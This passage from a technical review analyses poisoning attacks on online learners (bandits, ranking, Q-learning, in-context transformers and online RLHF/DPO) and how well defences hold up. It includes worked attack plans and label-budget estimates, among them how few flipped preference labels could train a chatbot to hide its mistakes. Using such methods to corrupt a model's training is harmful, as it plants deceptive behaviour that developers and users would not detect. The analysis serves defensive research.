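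| **Order of the cost** | log T | log T | log T |
| **Example** | 2,927 changes in 500,000 rounds, measured | At most about 2,000 (BatchRank) or 320 (TopRank) in 100,000 rounds, calculated | 11,265 rounds controlled out of 500,000, measured |

The examples involve different catalogues and goals, so the attacks can't be ranked by their totals. But the examples show that an attacker can succeed without tracking the learner's estimates, provided the attacker is present when the learner makes its early decisions.

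Robust ranking algorithms try to make those decisions harder to corrupt. Xie and colleagues run several copies of an elimination algorithm and use some of them only rarely, so that few false clicks reach those copies. An attacker who could recognise a list from a rarely used copy, perhaps because it contains an item that the others have dropped, might be able to concentrate false clicks there. In *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025) instead divide each item's clicks into blocks and use the majority result in each. Their regret bound adds a term of order LC, where C is approximately the number of rounds with false clicks. The version that takes C as an input starts by showing each item in 10C rounds. With ten films and 4,600 corrupted rounds, this would take 460,000 of the 500,000 rounds in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test.

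### What ranking shares with language model training

Some companies also collect preferences for language models from lists. Meta's annotators, for example, ranked several responses. When a labeller picks the best of four answers, the choice implies three preferences, so one false pick can have the same effect as three flipped labels, much as one false click can in TopRank.

Developers also work in batches and eliminate candidates, such as versions that test badly. In iterative DPO, one round's errors can carry over into the next through the reference policy. This carryover is weaker than the effect of a split in BatchRank, because uncorrupted labels in the next round can still reverse it.

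Position effects matter much less when labellers compare two answers. Labellers are supposed to read both, so the training system doesn't have to estimate which ones they saw. They may still favour the answer they read first, but showing the answers in random order cancels this bias on average.

Language models also have no small, fixed catalogue. The observation-free attack works because the learner can show each of ten films thousands of times and keep a separate record for each. A language model doesn't do this with its answers. A demoted answer may become rare, but the model has no list from which to remove it permanently.

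Learners like this may be more vulnerable to attack later in training than at the beginning. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) studies ranking models that many computers train together, where some of those computers may send false updates. These can be especially damaging late in training, when the honest updates have become small and a slight push is enough to reverse their combined direction.

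## How much an attacker gains from watching the learner

In Zuo and colleagues' ranking tests, an attacker who tracked the learner's averages made 30% to just over 50% fewer changes than one who followed a fixed rule, although both succeeded. An attacker may see which options the learner has just chosen, and may also follow what it has learned so far, such as its tallies or confidence bounds. An attacker who can't see the choices may need tens of times as much corruption, or more. Following the learner's state usually saves much less. The clearest exception is when the attacker has to lead the learner somewhere it would hardly ever go by chance.

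### Half of all labels, or 0.6%

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 preference labels for a chatbot. In 2% of the pairs (q = 0.02), one answer admits a mistake and the other hides it, and honest labellers prefer the admission 80% of the time (p = 0.8). The attacker wants the labels on those pairs to favour hiding the mistake.

An attacker who is blind to the pair can only flip labels at random. If it flips each label with probability f, the better answer wins with probability

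p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p − f(2p − 1)

This reaches ½ when f = (p − ½)/(2p − 1), which is ½ for any p. The attacker therefore has to flip half the labels, or 50,000, however rare the targeted pairs are. Doing so also makes every other preference in the dataset random, which the developer would surely notice.

An attacker who sees each pair and its label can leave the other 98% alone. Out of n labels, qn concern the targeted behaviour, and pqn of these favour the better answer. To bring that number down to half of qn, the attacker flips

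pqn − ½qn = q(p − ½)n

labels, a share of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%. That is 600 labels, or one for every 83 that the blind attacker flips. Most of the reduction comes from recognising the pair. An attacker who could do that but couldn't see the label would have to flip half of the targeted labels, or 1,000. Seeing the label saves the other 400, because the attacker no longer wastes flips on labels that already favour the worse answer.

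Watching the vote count only slightly reduces the number of flips an attacker needs here. A fixed-rule attacker who flips 37.5% of the honest votes for the better answer makes 600 flips on average, which leaves the two answers equally likely to win. To win about 97% of the time, it needs roughly 645 flips. An adaptive attacker can count the votes and stop as soon as it has flipped enough, which takes about 600 flips on average, or 7% fewer. This reduction shrinks as the data grow, because the extra flips the fixed-rule attacker needs as a safety margin increase only with the square root of the number of targeted pairs. With a million targeted pairs, the reduction would be about 0.3%.

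This calculation takes the mix of pairs as given. In a running loop, the labels affect which pairs come next, and an adaptive attacker might be able to exploit that.

### Following a dueling bandit's tallies

RUCB changes its comparisons in response to labels, but an attacker gains almost nothing by tracking its win counts. The simplest attack is a fixed rule that makes the target win every comparison it is in. For RUCB to compare the target only with itself at round T, every rival's upper bound against the target must have fallen to ½. Even if a rival loses every time, the exploration margin keeps its bound above ½ until it has been compared with the target 4α ln T times.

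With α = 1 and a million rounds, this means about 55 meetings. A rival that would win 70% of them without corruption has about 39 wins for the attacker to flip. If the attacker leaves some of those wins unflipped, RUCB needs more meetings before it drops the rival, and the total number of flips rises. Even an attacker who can see everything therefore needs about 350 flips on average for nine rivals, and the fixed rule already comes close to that minimum.

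### Seeing the choice before acting

In ordinary bandits, an attacker who acts after the learner's choice can do more damage than one who acts before it. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) considers K arms with rewards between 0 and 1. If the learner knows the attacker's budget C, a post-action attacker can add regret of order KC, compared with order C for a pre-action attacker.

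The factor of K comes from randomisation. A learner that allows for C units of corruption on an arm can't safely drop an arm that is worse than the best by Δ until it has played it about C/Δ times. Each of those plays adds Δ to regret, so each arm adds about C, and K arms add about KC. Against a pre-action attacker, the learner can draw its arms at random. The attacker may prepare a change for every arm, but the learner plays only one of them, so each arm receives about C/K units of corruption. The learner then needs only 1/K as many plays of each arm, and the total added regret falls to about C. With ten arms and C = 100, a post-action attacker adds about 1,000 to regret and a pre-action attacker adds about 100, leaving out constants.

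The difference is larger if the learner doesn't know the budget. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for this case has regret of order √(KT) + KC² against post-action attackers, up to logarithmic factors. Against pre-action attackers, corruption adds only a term linear in C to the regret of older algorithms.

If a learner's regret without corruption grows as √T, a post-action attacker can make its regret proportional to T with a budget of order √T. In a guarantee of the form √T + C^β, where C is the attacker's budget, (√T)^β must therefore be at least of order T, so β must be at least 2. Over a million rounds, a budget in the thousands may be enough for a post-action attacker, while a pre-action attacker needs a budget on the order of a million against a learner built to resist such attacks.

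These results measure how much an attacker gains from seeing the learner's choice. They don't measure the gain from following the learner's state, since both kinds of attacker may know the learner's history. The attack Wang and colleagues use as an illustration follows a fixed rule, lowering the best arm's reward whenever the learner plays that arm.

Attackers can often see which option the learner chose. Jun and colleagues point out that large services often use separate systems to choose an option, collect the reward and update the policy. An attacker who tampers with the data at the point where the service matches each reward to the chosen option sees both.

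The learner can reduce this advantage only if its choices are truly random. Liu and colleagues, who found the √d gap for linear bandits, use an algorithm that draws an arm at random from a fixed distribution in every round of an epoch. Earlier algorithms with a similar design specified only how many times to play each arm, so they lose the protection that randomness gives if they play the arms in a set order.

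### Waiting for a rare choice

Randomisation can also help an attacker who watches the learner's probabilities. Many randomised bandits, like Versatile-DB, divide what they observe by the probability of the choice that produced it. So if the learner plays an arm with probability 1%, changing the arm's observed reward by one unit shifts the estimate by 100.

A pre-action attacker can't exploit this. It has to prepare the change and use budget in every round, while the learner draws the arm only once in a hundred rounds, so each unit of budget still shifts the estimate by about one unit on average. A post-action attacker can wait until the learner draws the rare arm and then shift the estimate by the full 100 for each unit of budget. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) identifies this as the main difficulty in protecting such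 learners.

A fixed rule can't fully exploit the weakness, because an arm that is rare now may be common later. The fixed rule that steers Versatile-DB needs about 3,600 flips in the ten-arm example, and an attacker who knew the current probabilities might need fewer.

A better estimator can remove most of the advantage an attacker gains from watching the learner. Di and Gu study linear bandits whose true rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. Their algorithm limits how much each observation can affect the estimate, using a separate bound for each action that doesn't grow large merely because the action is rare. If the learner knows the corruption level C, its regret is of order d√T + dC, which matches the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound, from Liu and colleagues, was √(d³T) + dC. With d = 100 features, T = 1,000,000 rounds and no corruption, the first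 term falls from about 1,000,000, which guarantees nothing, to about 100,000.

For general sets of actions, however, the algorithm is impractical because it must go through a list that grows exponentially with d. The remaining dC term is no worse than for linear bandits with fixed rewards. In dueling bandits, an attacker can do damage of that order by hiding the best arm for a while, without knowing any probabilities.

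### Leading the learner to a distant state

The strongest evidence that tracking the learner's state helps an attacker comes from reinforcement learning problems in which each action affects what the learner faces next. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on a learner that uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for every action in every state. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but 10% of the time it acts at random.

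Their main example is a row of five states with a goal at the right end. Every move has a penalty of 0.1 and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the best policy is always to go right. The attacker wants the learner to go right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should walk into the wall. To teach this, the attacker has to change rewards while the learner is in the leftmost state, but the learner has no reason to go there.

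A fixed-rule attacker, whose changes depend only on the state, the action and the next state, mostly has to wait for the learner to move left by accident. A rule that made left moves attractive would keep the learner moving left, which isn't the target policy. If the rule makes right moves attractive, the learner goes left only about once in 20 moves. With four states before the goal, a learner that starts next to the goal takes about 8,000 moves on average to reach the far end, according to the recursion in the paper's appendix. A fifth state would raise this to about 153,000.

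An adaptive attacker can read the table and change its incentives as training proceeds:

1. It rewards moves to the left until the learner arrives at the far end.
2. It teaches the learner to walk into the wall there.
3. It works back towards the start, teaching each state in turn to go right.

The order matters because if the attacker first taught the learner to go right in the second state from the left, the learner would rarely get past that state to the leftmost one. The attacker can also use the table to work out how large each change must be to make the action it wants look best.

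In simulations of 100,000 steps, the learner departed from the target policy for 9,430 steps under a fixed rule and about 30 under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the fixed-rule attacker by only 0.2, but raising the limit helped the fixed-rule attacks only slightly. Zhang and colleagues then gave both kinds of attacker a limit of 2 and tested them on chains of 3 to 12 states. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain under the best fixed rule they found, but linearly under the adaptive attacks.

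Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid-like environments their adaptive attack takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. For fixed rules, they prove only that one particular rule takes at most exponentially many steps. The proof does not rule out a faster fixed rule, so the evidence that fixed rules are slow comes from the experiments.

The polynomial bound also requires two conditions. First, the attacker must care about only a few states, roughly the logarithm of the total number, because each additional state multiplies part of the bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate. With two actions and 10% exploration, that factor is 20. Second, the attacker must be free to make large changes. When Zhang and colleagues limited each change to 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed rules.

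Watching the learner can save the attacker a lot of time, but it may not reduce the amount of corruption needed. Zhang and colleagues count the steps at which the learner's policy differs from the target, not the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. We therefore can't infer from their result whether an adaptive attacker would need fewer false labels.

A standard dueling bandit has no distant states either, since it can compare any two arms in any round. The result matters for preference learning mainly if the attacker wants answers that the model would produce only after several earlier changes. Even then, a flipped label changes the data by a fixed amount, so the attacker may be unable to make the large interventions that the adaptive attack relies on.

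### A learner trained to resist fixed rules

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) compares the two kinds of attacker directly. The learner is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It uses the record of its earlier choices and rewards to pick the next arm. Its weights stay fixed, so the attacker corrupts what the model learns from its context rather than its training.

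Each test has five arms and 500 rounds. In each round, the learner has a 40% chance of receiving the attacker's reward instead of the honest one. The fixed-rule attacker adds a set amount to each arm's reward. The adaptive attacker is a second transformer that sets the reported reward based on the history. Neither attacker can choose when to intervene, so the comparison leaves out one of the main potential benefits of watching the learner, saving corruption for the right moment.

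The table shows average regret, which would be about 167 for a learner choosing arms at random. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, draws a plausible value for each arm and plays the arm with the highest draw. The attackers in its row were trained against it, and those in the other rows were trained against a defended transformer.

| Learner | No attack | Fixed-rule attacker | Adaptive attacker |
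|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with no defence | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Transformer trained against fixed rules | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 94.3 | 104.2 |

Adapting to the learner makes the biggest difference against the transformer trained to resist fixed rules, nearly quadrupling regret. Against Thompson sampling, a fixed rule already multiplies regret by ten. The adaptive attacker's average is slightly higher, but its margin of error is about 27 points, so the experiment shows no clear gain. Results for UCB and for two bandits designed to withstand corruption are similarly mixed.

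These results suggest that an attacker has little reason to adapt to a learner that a simple rule already defeats, and that developers should test defences against adaptive attackers as well as fixed rules. Training against adaptive attackers cut regret under adaptive attack from 88.1 to 37.1, but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

### Attacks that watch nothing

Some attacks succeed even when the attacker can't see the learner's choices. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, by Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, introduced the three-phase plan that Chattopadhyay and colleagues later used for rankings. The attacker commits to its changes before the learner picks an arm and never finds out which arm the learner picked.

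In one simulation, two arms have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and the attacker wants UCB to play the worse one over 50,000 rounds. For the first 34 rounds, the attacker sets both arms' rewards to 0, so UCB plays each arm about 17 times. The better arm's average is now 0 and its upper bound is √(ln 50,000 / 17), or just under 0.80. For the next 66 rounds, the attacker sets the worse arm's reward to 1 and the better arm's to 0, and then stops. Uncorrupted rewards keep the worse arm's average near 0.8, while the better arm's upper bound stays just below that, so UCB almost never plays the better arm again. The attacker has corrupted 100 rounds, or 0.2% of the run.

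For UCB with K arms, the number of corrupted rounds is of order K log T/μ², where T is the length of the run and μ is the target arm's average reward. This grows with T no faster than in Jun and colleagues' basic attack, which tracks every choice the learner makes. But the constant factor can be far larger, because the attacker has to hold every other arm's upper confidence bound below μ. A target that averages 0.08 instead of 0.8 takes about 100 times as many corrupted rounds.

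As in the ranking version, the attacker must know the algorithm and the length of the run. It must also know the average rewards or estimate them from uncorrupted rewards during the first phase.

The same attack worked on Thompson sampling with 100 corrupted rounds and on ε-greedy with 300. Xu and colleagues trace the weakness to the algorithms' reliance on only each arm's average reward and play count. They prove that every algorithm of this kind with sublinear regret is vulnerable in at least some problems. RUCB similarly uses only the number of times each pair of arms has been compared and the share of those comparisons each arm won, so a similar attack might work on it, although the theorem covers only ordinary bandits.

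EXP3 resists the attack. It keeps choosing at random, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards fixed before each draw. Seeing the choices of a learner of this kind gives an attacker a large advantage. An attacker who can't see EXP3's choices needs corruption in proportion to T, but Ma and Zhou's attack shows that one who can see them needs only about √T in favourable cases.

An attacker may even be able to finish the attack before the learner starts. Many services begin with historical data, and *Beyond Reward Suppression* studies an attacker who adds fake records to that history. If the target's average reward is well above the lowest possible value, the attacker needs on the order of K log T fake records to make UCB choose the target in every later round. Attacks during the run require a similar order of corruption.

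The attack needs far more records, on the order of T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), when the target's honest rewards are almost always the minimum, because these gradually dilute the fake high rewards. The paper proves that no attack of this kind on UCB can improve on that order.

In a test with ten films and a million rounds, the target was a film that only 1.6% of its raters liked. The paper's formula gives about 127,000 fake records, roughly 70% of them praise for the target. A rival attack saw every choice the learner made and intervened whenever it chose another film. It intervened in nearly half of the rounds, about four times the number of fake records. But it only lowered the other films' rewards and never raised the target's, so the test mainly shows the value of promoting an unpopular target. An attacker who could both watch the run and promote the target might have done better than either.

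### Targets that no attacker can reach

A click is either 0 or 1, and a star rating runs from one to five. Limits like these can prevent an attacker from reaching some targets, however closely the attacker watches the learner.

Zhang and colleagues calculate one such limit. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, it can shift an action's long-run value by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the learner gives to the next step's rewards. With γ = 0.9, this is 10Δ. The attacker can lower the best action's value and raise the target action's value by that amount, so it can close a gap of at most 20Δ. In the five-state chain, no attacker limited to changes below 0.0069 can keep the learner on the target policy in the long run. A wider real gap between good and bad actions therefore protects the learner, whatever the attacker knows.

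Keeping rewards within a fixed range can block an attack, even when the attacker may change each reward by as much as the range allows. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) keeps all rewards between 0 and 1. It lets the attacker change a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, because altering the target's own rewards in most rounds would require too much corruption.

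Suppose the learner makes two choices in a row. The target policy's first choice earns 0.1 and leads to a state where the policy earns another 0.1. A rival first choice leads to a state where the target policy earns 0.9. The attacker can cut the reward for the rival choice to 0, but the rival's total is still 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the target. If the attacker could report a reward of −1 for the rival choice, its total would fall to −0.1 and the attack would work.

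Rangi and colleagues show that the attacker can get around the limit by also replacing the learner's actions. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. This fixed rule can steer any learner whose regret is of the best possible order, with total manipulation of about √T. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but it must be able to override the learner's actions, which someone who only falsifies labels cannot do.

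An attacker cannot achieve some other targets, because the learner's model gives similar options similar values. Suppose a learner scores summarisers by a weighted sum of their features, and B's features lie midway between those of A and C. B's score is then always the average of the other two, so no set of false labels can make the learner score B above both.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a general test for such cases in reinforcement learning problems with linear structure. The test checks whether some reward function leaves the rewards along the target's own path unchanged and still makes the target strictly best there. A standard optimisation method can determine this. If no such function exists, there is at least one standard learner, with no special defence, against which any successful attack needs a budget proportional to T.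 The test also separated easy-to-poison environments from hard ones in experiments that approximated more complex environments as linear.

A dueling bandit that keeps a separate tally for each pair has no such protection against an attacker who can intercept all of the target's comparisons.

### The gain in each setting

| Setting | Gain from seeing the choice | Further gain from following the learner's state |
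|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix of labelled pairs | Large: 50 times fewer flips in the example, or 83 times if the attacker also sees the labels | Small, and shrinking as the data grow |
| RUCB | Large compared with blind flipping | Almost none |
| UCB, for bandits and rankings | A constant factor in long runs, but a large one if the target is rarely rewarded | A constant factor: about 30% to just over 50% in ranking tests |
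| Randomised bandits such as EXP3 and Versatile-DB | Large: a budget of order √T or less can replace one of order T | Unknown, but possibly large when the attacker can wait for rare choices |
| Robust linear bandits that know the budget | A factor of up to √d | At most a constant or logarithmic factor in the worst case for dueling bandits |
| Q-learning with distant states | Not measured | Large in time if the attacker can make big changes, unknown in total corruption |
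| Transformers that learn from context | Not measured | Large against a model trained only to resist fixed rules |

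## Whether the bandit attacks carry over to online RLHF

The attacks proven to need the least corruption act on learners that choose from a short list of arms or items, whereas a language model builds each answer from a long series of words. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (2025), Yang, Lyu and colleagues come closer to that case by attacking a learner that takes a series of actions and gets only comparisons as feedback. They try to prove that an attacker can bring the learner close to a target policy by flipping few labels. The proof of closeness has a gap, and their limit on the number of flips is only a limit on the number of labels the learner requests.

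### Turning comparisons into rewards

The attack is aimed at the Preference-to-Reward (P2R) interface, which Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, designed so that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms could learn from comparisons. The algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory (a series of states and actions), and P2R supplies a number:

1. At the start, P2R runs a random policy once and keeps the result as its reference trajectory. It also starts with a set of reward functions that might be the true one.
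2. If P2R has already estimated the reward of the requested trajectory, it returns the stored number.
3. Otherwise, it checks whether the remaining reward functions nearly agree on how much better or worse the trajectory is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference and asks nobody.
4. If they disagree, it asks people to compare the trajectory with the reference m times and converts the share of wins into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 64.6% wins means a difference of 0.6.
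5. It stores the result and permanently discards every reward function that doesn't fit the stored results closely enough.

People have to judge at most about d trajectories, where d is the Eluder dimension of the set of reward functions. This is the length of the longest list of trajectories in which no reward is determined by the earlier ones. It equals the number of trajectories if each can have any reward, and is roughly the number of features if rewards are weighted sums of features. The total number of comparisons is therefore at most about d × m, however long the algorithm runs.

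### Making everything else look worthless

The attacker doesn't change the label if the target policy could have produced the trajectory. For any other trajectory, it replaces the label with a random draw in which the trajectory wins with probability σ(−r₀), where r₀ is the reference's true reward. People would label the trajectory this way if its reward were zero. If r₀ is 0.2, every such trajectory wins about 45% of its comparisons.

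This is a fixed-rule attacker, but it needs to know r₀ and to recognise the target policy's trajectories.

Yang and colleagues first prove that the target policy is optimal under the false rewards, because only its trajectories earn any reward and no other policy produces them more often. They then prove that, if the false rewards belong to the set of functions that P2R starts with, the learner will with high probability return a policy whose value under those rewards is within ε of the best.

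The attack was tested on an 11 × 11 grid. Each episode starts in the centre and lasts five moves. The average reward is 0.8 for moving right, 0.7 for moving up, 0.5 for staying put, 0.3 for moving left and 0.2 for moving down. Each move has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. Labellers compare single moves in particular cells, not whole episodes, so there are 605 combinations of cell and move to judge. The attacker wants the learner to move down everywhere, and the reference is a move down from the centre.

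Averaged over five runs, the learner mostly moved right without the attack and mostly moved down with it. The number of attacked moves also grew more slowly than the number of moves, but this would happen with P2R under any attack, even one that fails, because P2R queries each combination of cell and move only once. In five moves the agent can act only in the 41 cells within four steps of the centre, which have 164 moves other than down, so the number of attacked moves can't exceed 164.

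### An unlucky reference

The attack's rule works only if the reference is one of the target policy's own trajectories or has a true reward of exactly zero. In the grid world, only moves down meet this condition. A random policy that chose all five moves equally often would supply a suitable reference one time in five.

Suppose the reference is staying in the centre, which is worth 0.5. The attacker makes the other non-target moves look 0.5 worse than the reference, and honest labels make moving down look 0.3 worse. But P2R never requests a label comparing the reference with itself, because the difference is zero under every reward function. Staying in the centre therefore looks better than any other move, so the learner has no incentive to leave.

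An attacker could avoid this by also flipping comparisons that the target loses, as in the attack on RUCB. If moving down beat the reference 60% of the time, it would appear to be worth 0.4 more than the reference. Yang and colleagues don't analyse this version.

### Close in value but not in behaviour

A policy can be nearly optimal under the false rewards and still behave differently from the target policy. Yang and colleagues claim that the two policies' distributions over trajectories differ by at most ε/H in total variation, where H is the number of moves in an episode. Total variation is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event.

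Their proof shows that the probability of leaving the target's trajectories, weighted by the true rewards of those trajectories, is at most ε. It then sets all those rewards to H, the highest possible value, on the grounds that the inequality holds for every reward function. But the policy the learner returns depends on the rewards, so the proof can't change them afterwards. The inequality does imply that the unweighted probability is at most ε divided by the smallest true reward of any target trajectory.

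This matters most for bad targets, which an attacker is likely to choose. With ε = 0.1 and H = 5, the claimed limit is 2%. If every target trajectory has a value of only 0.05, a policy that never follows the target still comes within 0.1 of the best possible value, so the distance can be 100%.

In the grid world, five moves down earn a total reward of 1.0. The corrected limit would be 10% if people compared whole episodes. If they compared single moves, each departure from the target would lower the total by only 0.2 under the false rewards, so a policy within 0.1 of the best could make one wrong move in half of all episodes. The learner may follow the target more closely than these limits guarantee, and in the simulations it mostly moved down.

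### A bound that covers every label

Yang and colleagues give a bound of order d²/(ε²α²) on the number of flips, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in reward. To prove it, they multiply the largest number of trajectories that people can be asked about by m, the number of comparisons for each. This counts every label that P2R requests, so the same bound would hold for an attacker who flipped all the labels or flipped them at random.

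Wang and colleagues had already given a bound of this form for all the comparisons P2R requests. Their bound uses g, the reward error that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate, in place of ε. In the grid world, g is 0.005 and ε is 0.1, so writing ε instead of g makes the bound look 400 times smaller.

We can estimate the share of false labels in the grid world by assuming that the learner asks about every move it can reach except the reference. That makes 204 moves, of which 164 are not down. Redrawing the labels on those 164 moves at random reverses about 51% of them, or 41% of all labels. The attacker could reverse fewer labels by flipping only wins, and only enough of them to lower each move's win rate to 45%. This takes about 14% of the labels on the 164 moves, or 11% of all labels.

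In the ten-arm example with RUCB, by contrast, the attacker flipped 0.18% of the labels, largely because RUCB keeps comparing the target with itself after settling on it. P2R stops requesting labels, and the total number of flips against it doesn't grow with the length of the run. That is better for the attacker than logarithmic growth, but nobody has shown that this total is a small fraction of the data.

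### A defence tested against almost no corruption

Yang and colleagues also propose a defence, Robust Preference-to-Reward (R-P2R), for attackers who can flip at most C labels on each trajectory. The learner has to know C. It asks for more comparisons when C is large, and it raises every share of wins from o to

o + γ(1 − o), where γ = C/(C + m)

With C = 10 and m = 90, for example, a trajectory with 40% wins is treated as having 46%. This is meant to give another chance to trajectories that an attacker may have demoted. But the formula is the same for every trajectory, so it never changes their order. If false labels have ranked moving right below moving down, the adjustment doesn't correct that.

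The theorem's protection comes from the extra comparisons. In the proof, C flips can shift the share of wins by C/m, and the upward adjustment adds an error of up to another C/m, so the same proof would give a slightly better guarantee without the adjustment.

The number of comparisons for each trajectory has to be the larger of

256 d ln(4d/δ)/(ε₀²α²) and 32C√d/(αε₀)

In the test, d = 605, δ = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.0025 and α = 0.196. The first expression is then about 8.0 × 10¹², or 8 trillion comparisons for one move in one cell. That is roughly a thousand from every person alive. The test sets C to 8√d ln(4d/δ)/(ε₀α), the value at which the two expressions are equal, which is about 5.0 million. (If the square root also covers the logarithm, C is about 1.4 million.)

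In either case, the attacker can flip fewer than one label in a million. Moving right beats the reference 64.6% of the time, so making it look worse than moving down takes more than a trillion flips. Ordinary P2R would have survived this attack too. R-P2R under attack chose the best move 24,429,701 times out of 25 million, and P2R without an attack did so 24,429,805 times, both of which round to 97.72%. Such close results are expected when so few labels are flipped, so they provide little evidence about the defence.

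Allowing for more flips doesn't help, because the required number of comparisons rises with C. With these settings, the theorem covers at most about one false label in 1.6 million on any trajectory. The same paper's attack flips about half the labels on the moves it targets, which is far above that limit.

### Guarantees that don't rely on repeated questions

A learner can also limit the effect of each false label without asking the same question many times. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the learner compares each episode with a fixed reference only once. The attacker sees the honest label and can flip up to C labels over K episodes. Like RCDB, the learner gives uncertain labels less weight and needs an upper limit on C.

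Their learner tries to improve the worst outcomes, not the average. If q is the share of outcomes it cares about, its regret is at most of the order

(d/κ)√(K/q) + dC/(κq)

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, when it knows how its actions change the environment. Here d and κ mean the same as in RCDB's bound. With q = 1, the learner cares about the average and the two bounds have the same order. With q = 0.2, it cares about the worst fifth. The first term then grows by a factor of 2.2, but the corruption term grows fivefold, because false labels about rare bad outcomes can distort the whole objective.

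In a small test with 6,000 episodes and 20 flips, this learner's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four attacks. A version that gave every label the same weight had roughly twice as much regret. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes did better than both, because it allowed for less uncertainty. But at 80 flips, in all ten runs, its confidence sets failed to contain the true reward. The theorem also requires the learner to solve its planning problem exactly. The test did this by listing every policy, which isn't possible for a language model.

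Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources, such as annotators and AI judges, that each label every comparison. Each source's probability of preferring one trajectory may differ from the ideal by a total of at most ω over K episodes. Their algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 20, the two terms are 50 and 20. A learner that treated the labels as unbiased could have regret of order ω√K, or 2,000.

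However, every source has to stay within the budget. An annotator who reverses every label on pairs that honest people split 70 to 30 uses 0.4 of the budget per label, so a budget of 20 is gone after 50 labels. If one annotator in four does this for the whole run, ω grows in proportion to K, and the bound guarantees nothing even though the other three are honest.

### Guarantees for DPO

Some guarantees for DPO cover fixed datasets with false labels. Earlier theory covered only random flips at a known rate, but *SquareχPO* (2025) allows Huber corruption, in which each label has a fixed chance of coming from an arbitrary source. For random flips, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) improves the error from order n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, the order of the error falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Neither result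 covers false labels that change which pairs the learner sees next.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers that case. In each round, its algorithm, DPO-COV, compares one answer from the current model with one from the reference model, then retrains on all the labels so far. It estimates a correction for each label and penalizes each unit of correction by λ, which in effect caps the label's weight at λ. With λ = 0.7, a label that contradicts the model so strongly that ordinary DPO would give it a weight of 0.9 gets 0.7 instead.

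For the online version, the average shortfall after T rounds is at most of order √(S/T), apart from logarithmic factors and terms for the problem's difficulty. S is the total corruption, measured as shifts in the log-odds of each label. If an answer leads by 1 in log-odds, reversing its chances takes a shift of 2. Making an evenly matched answer win 99% of the time takes a shift of 4.6. Making it win every time takes an infinite shift, so the theorem does not cover the simplest attack on RUCB, in which the target never loses.

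The theorem also doesn't show whether capping the weights helps. If scores range from 0 to R, it requires λ to be at least σ(R). But no label can have a weight above σ(R), since the model can't put the recorded winner more than R points behind, so the estimated corrections are always zero under the theorem's conditions. Its constants are also so large that with R = 1, a million rounds and S = 100, the limit is at least 29 times the whole range of the scores.

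The experiments are small, but they are a better guide to what the algorithm does. After three rounds of online training, the DPO-COV model won 7.87% of comparisons with an older GPT-4 model, compared with 6.58% for ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues added no false labels in this test, but they reversed a random 25% of the labels in a separate test on a fixed dataset. There, DPO-COV won 6.50% and ordinary DPO 6.03%, while a version with only the cap, set much lower at λ = 0.1, won 6.80%. None of these tests included an attacker who chose which labels to flip.

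### From a grid to a language model

Yang and colleagues' rule would probably fail if applied literally to a language model. Their target policy always does the same thing in the same situation, so it has exactly one answer to each prompt. If that answer has 20 words and the model gives each of them a 30% chance, the model would write the whole answer about once in 29 billion attempts. Until then, the attacker would make every answer look equally worthless, so the learner would get no information about how to move closer to the target. An attacker would have to target a kind of behaviour instead, such as hiding mistakes, and favour any answer that shows it.

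The target behaviour also has to overcome the pull towards the reference policy. In a bandit, a target that wins slightly more than half its comparisons can eventually take over. In RLHF and DPO, a lead in score only multiplies the reference odds by e^(lead/β). Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers hide a mistake, and the attacker wants to raise that to 50%. Suppose also that training fits the labels perfectly and that the other answers all have equal scores. The odds then have to rise by a factor of 99, which requires a lead of 4.6β. To produce that lead, the labels have to favour hiding the mistake 61% of the time if β = 0.1, and 99% of the time if β = 1. Iterative DPO can weaken the pull by replacing the reference after each round.

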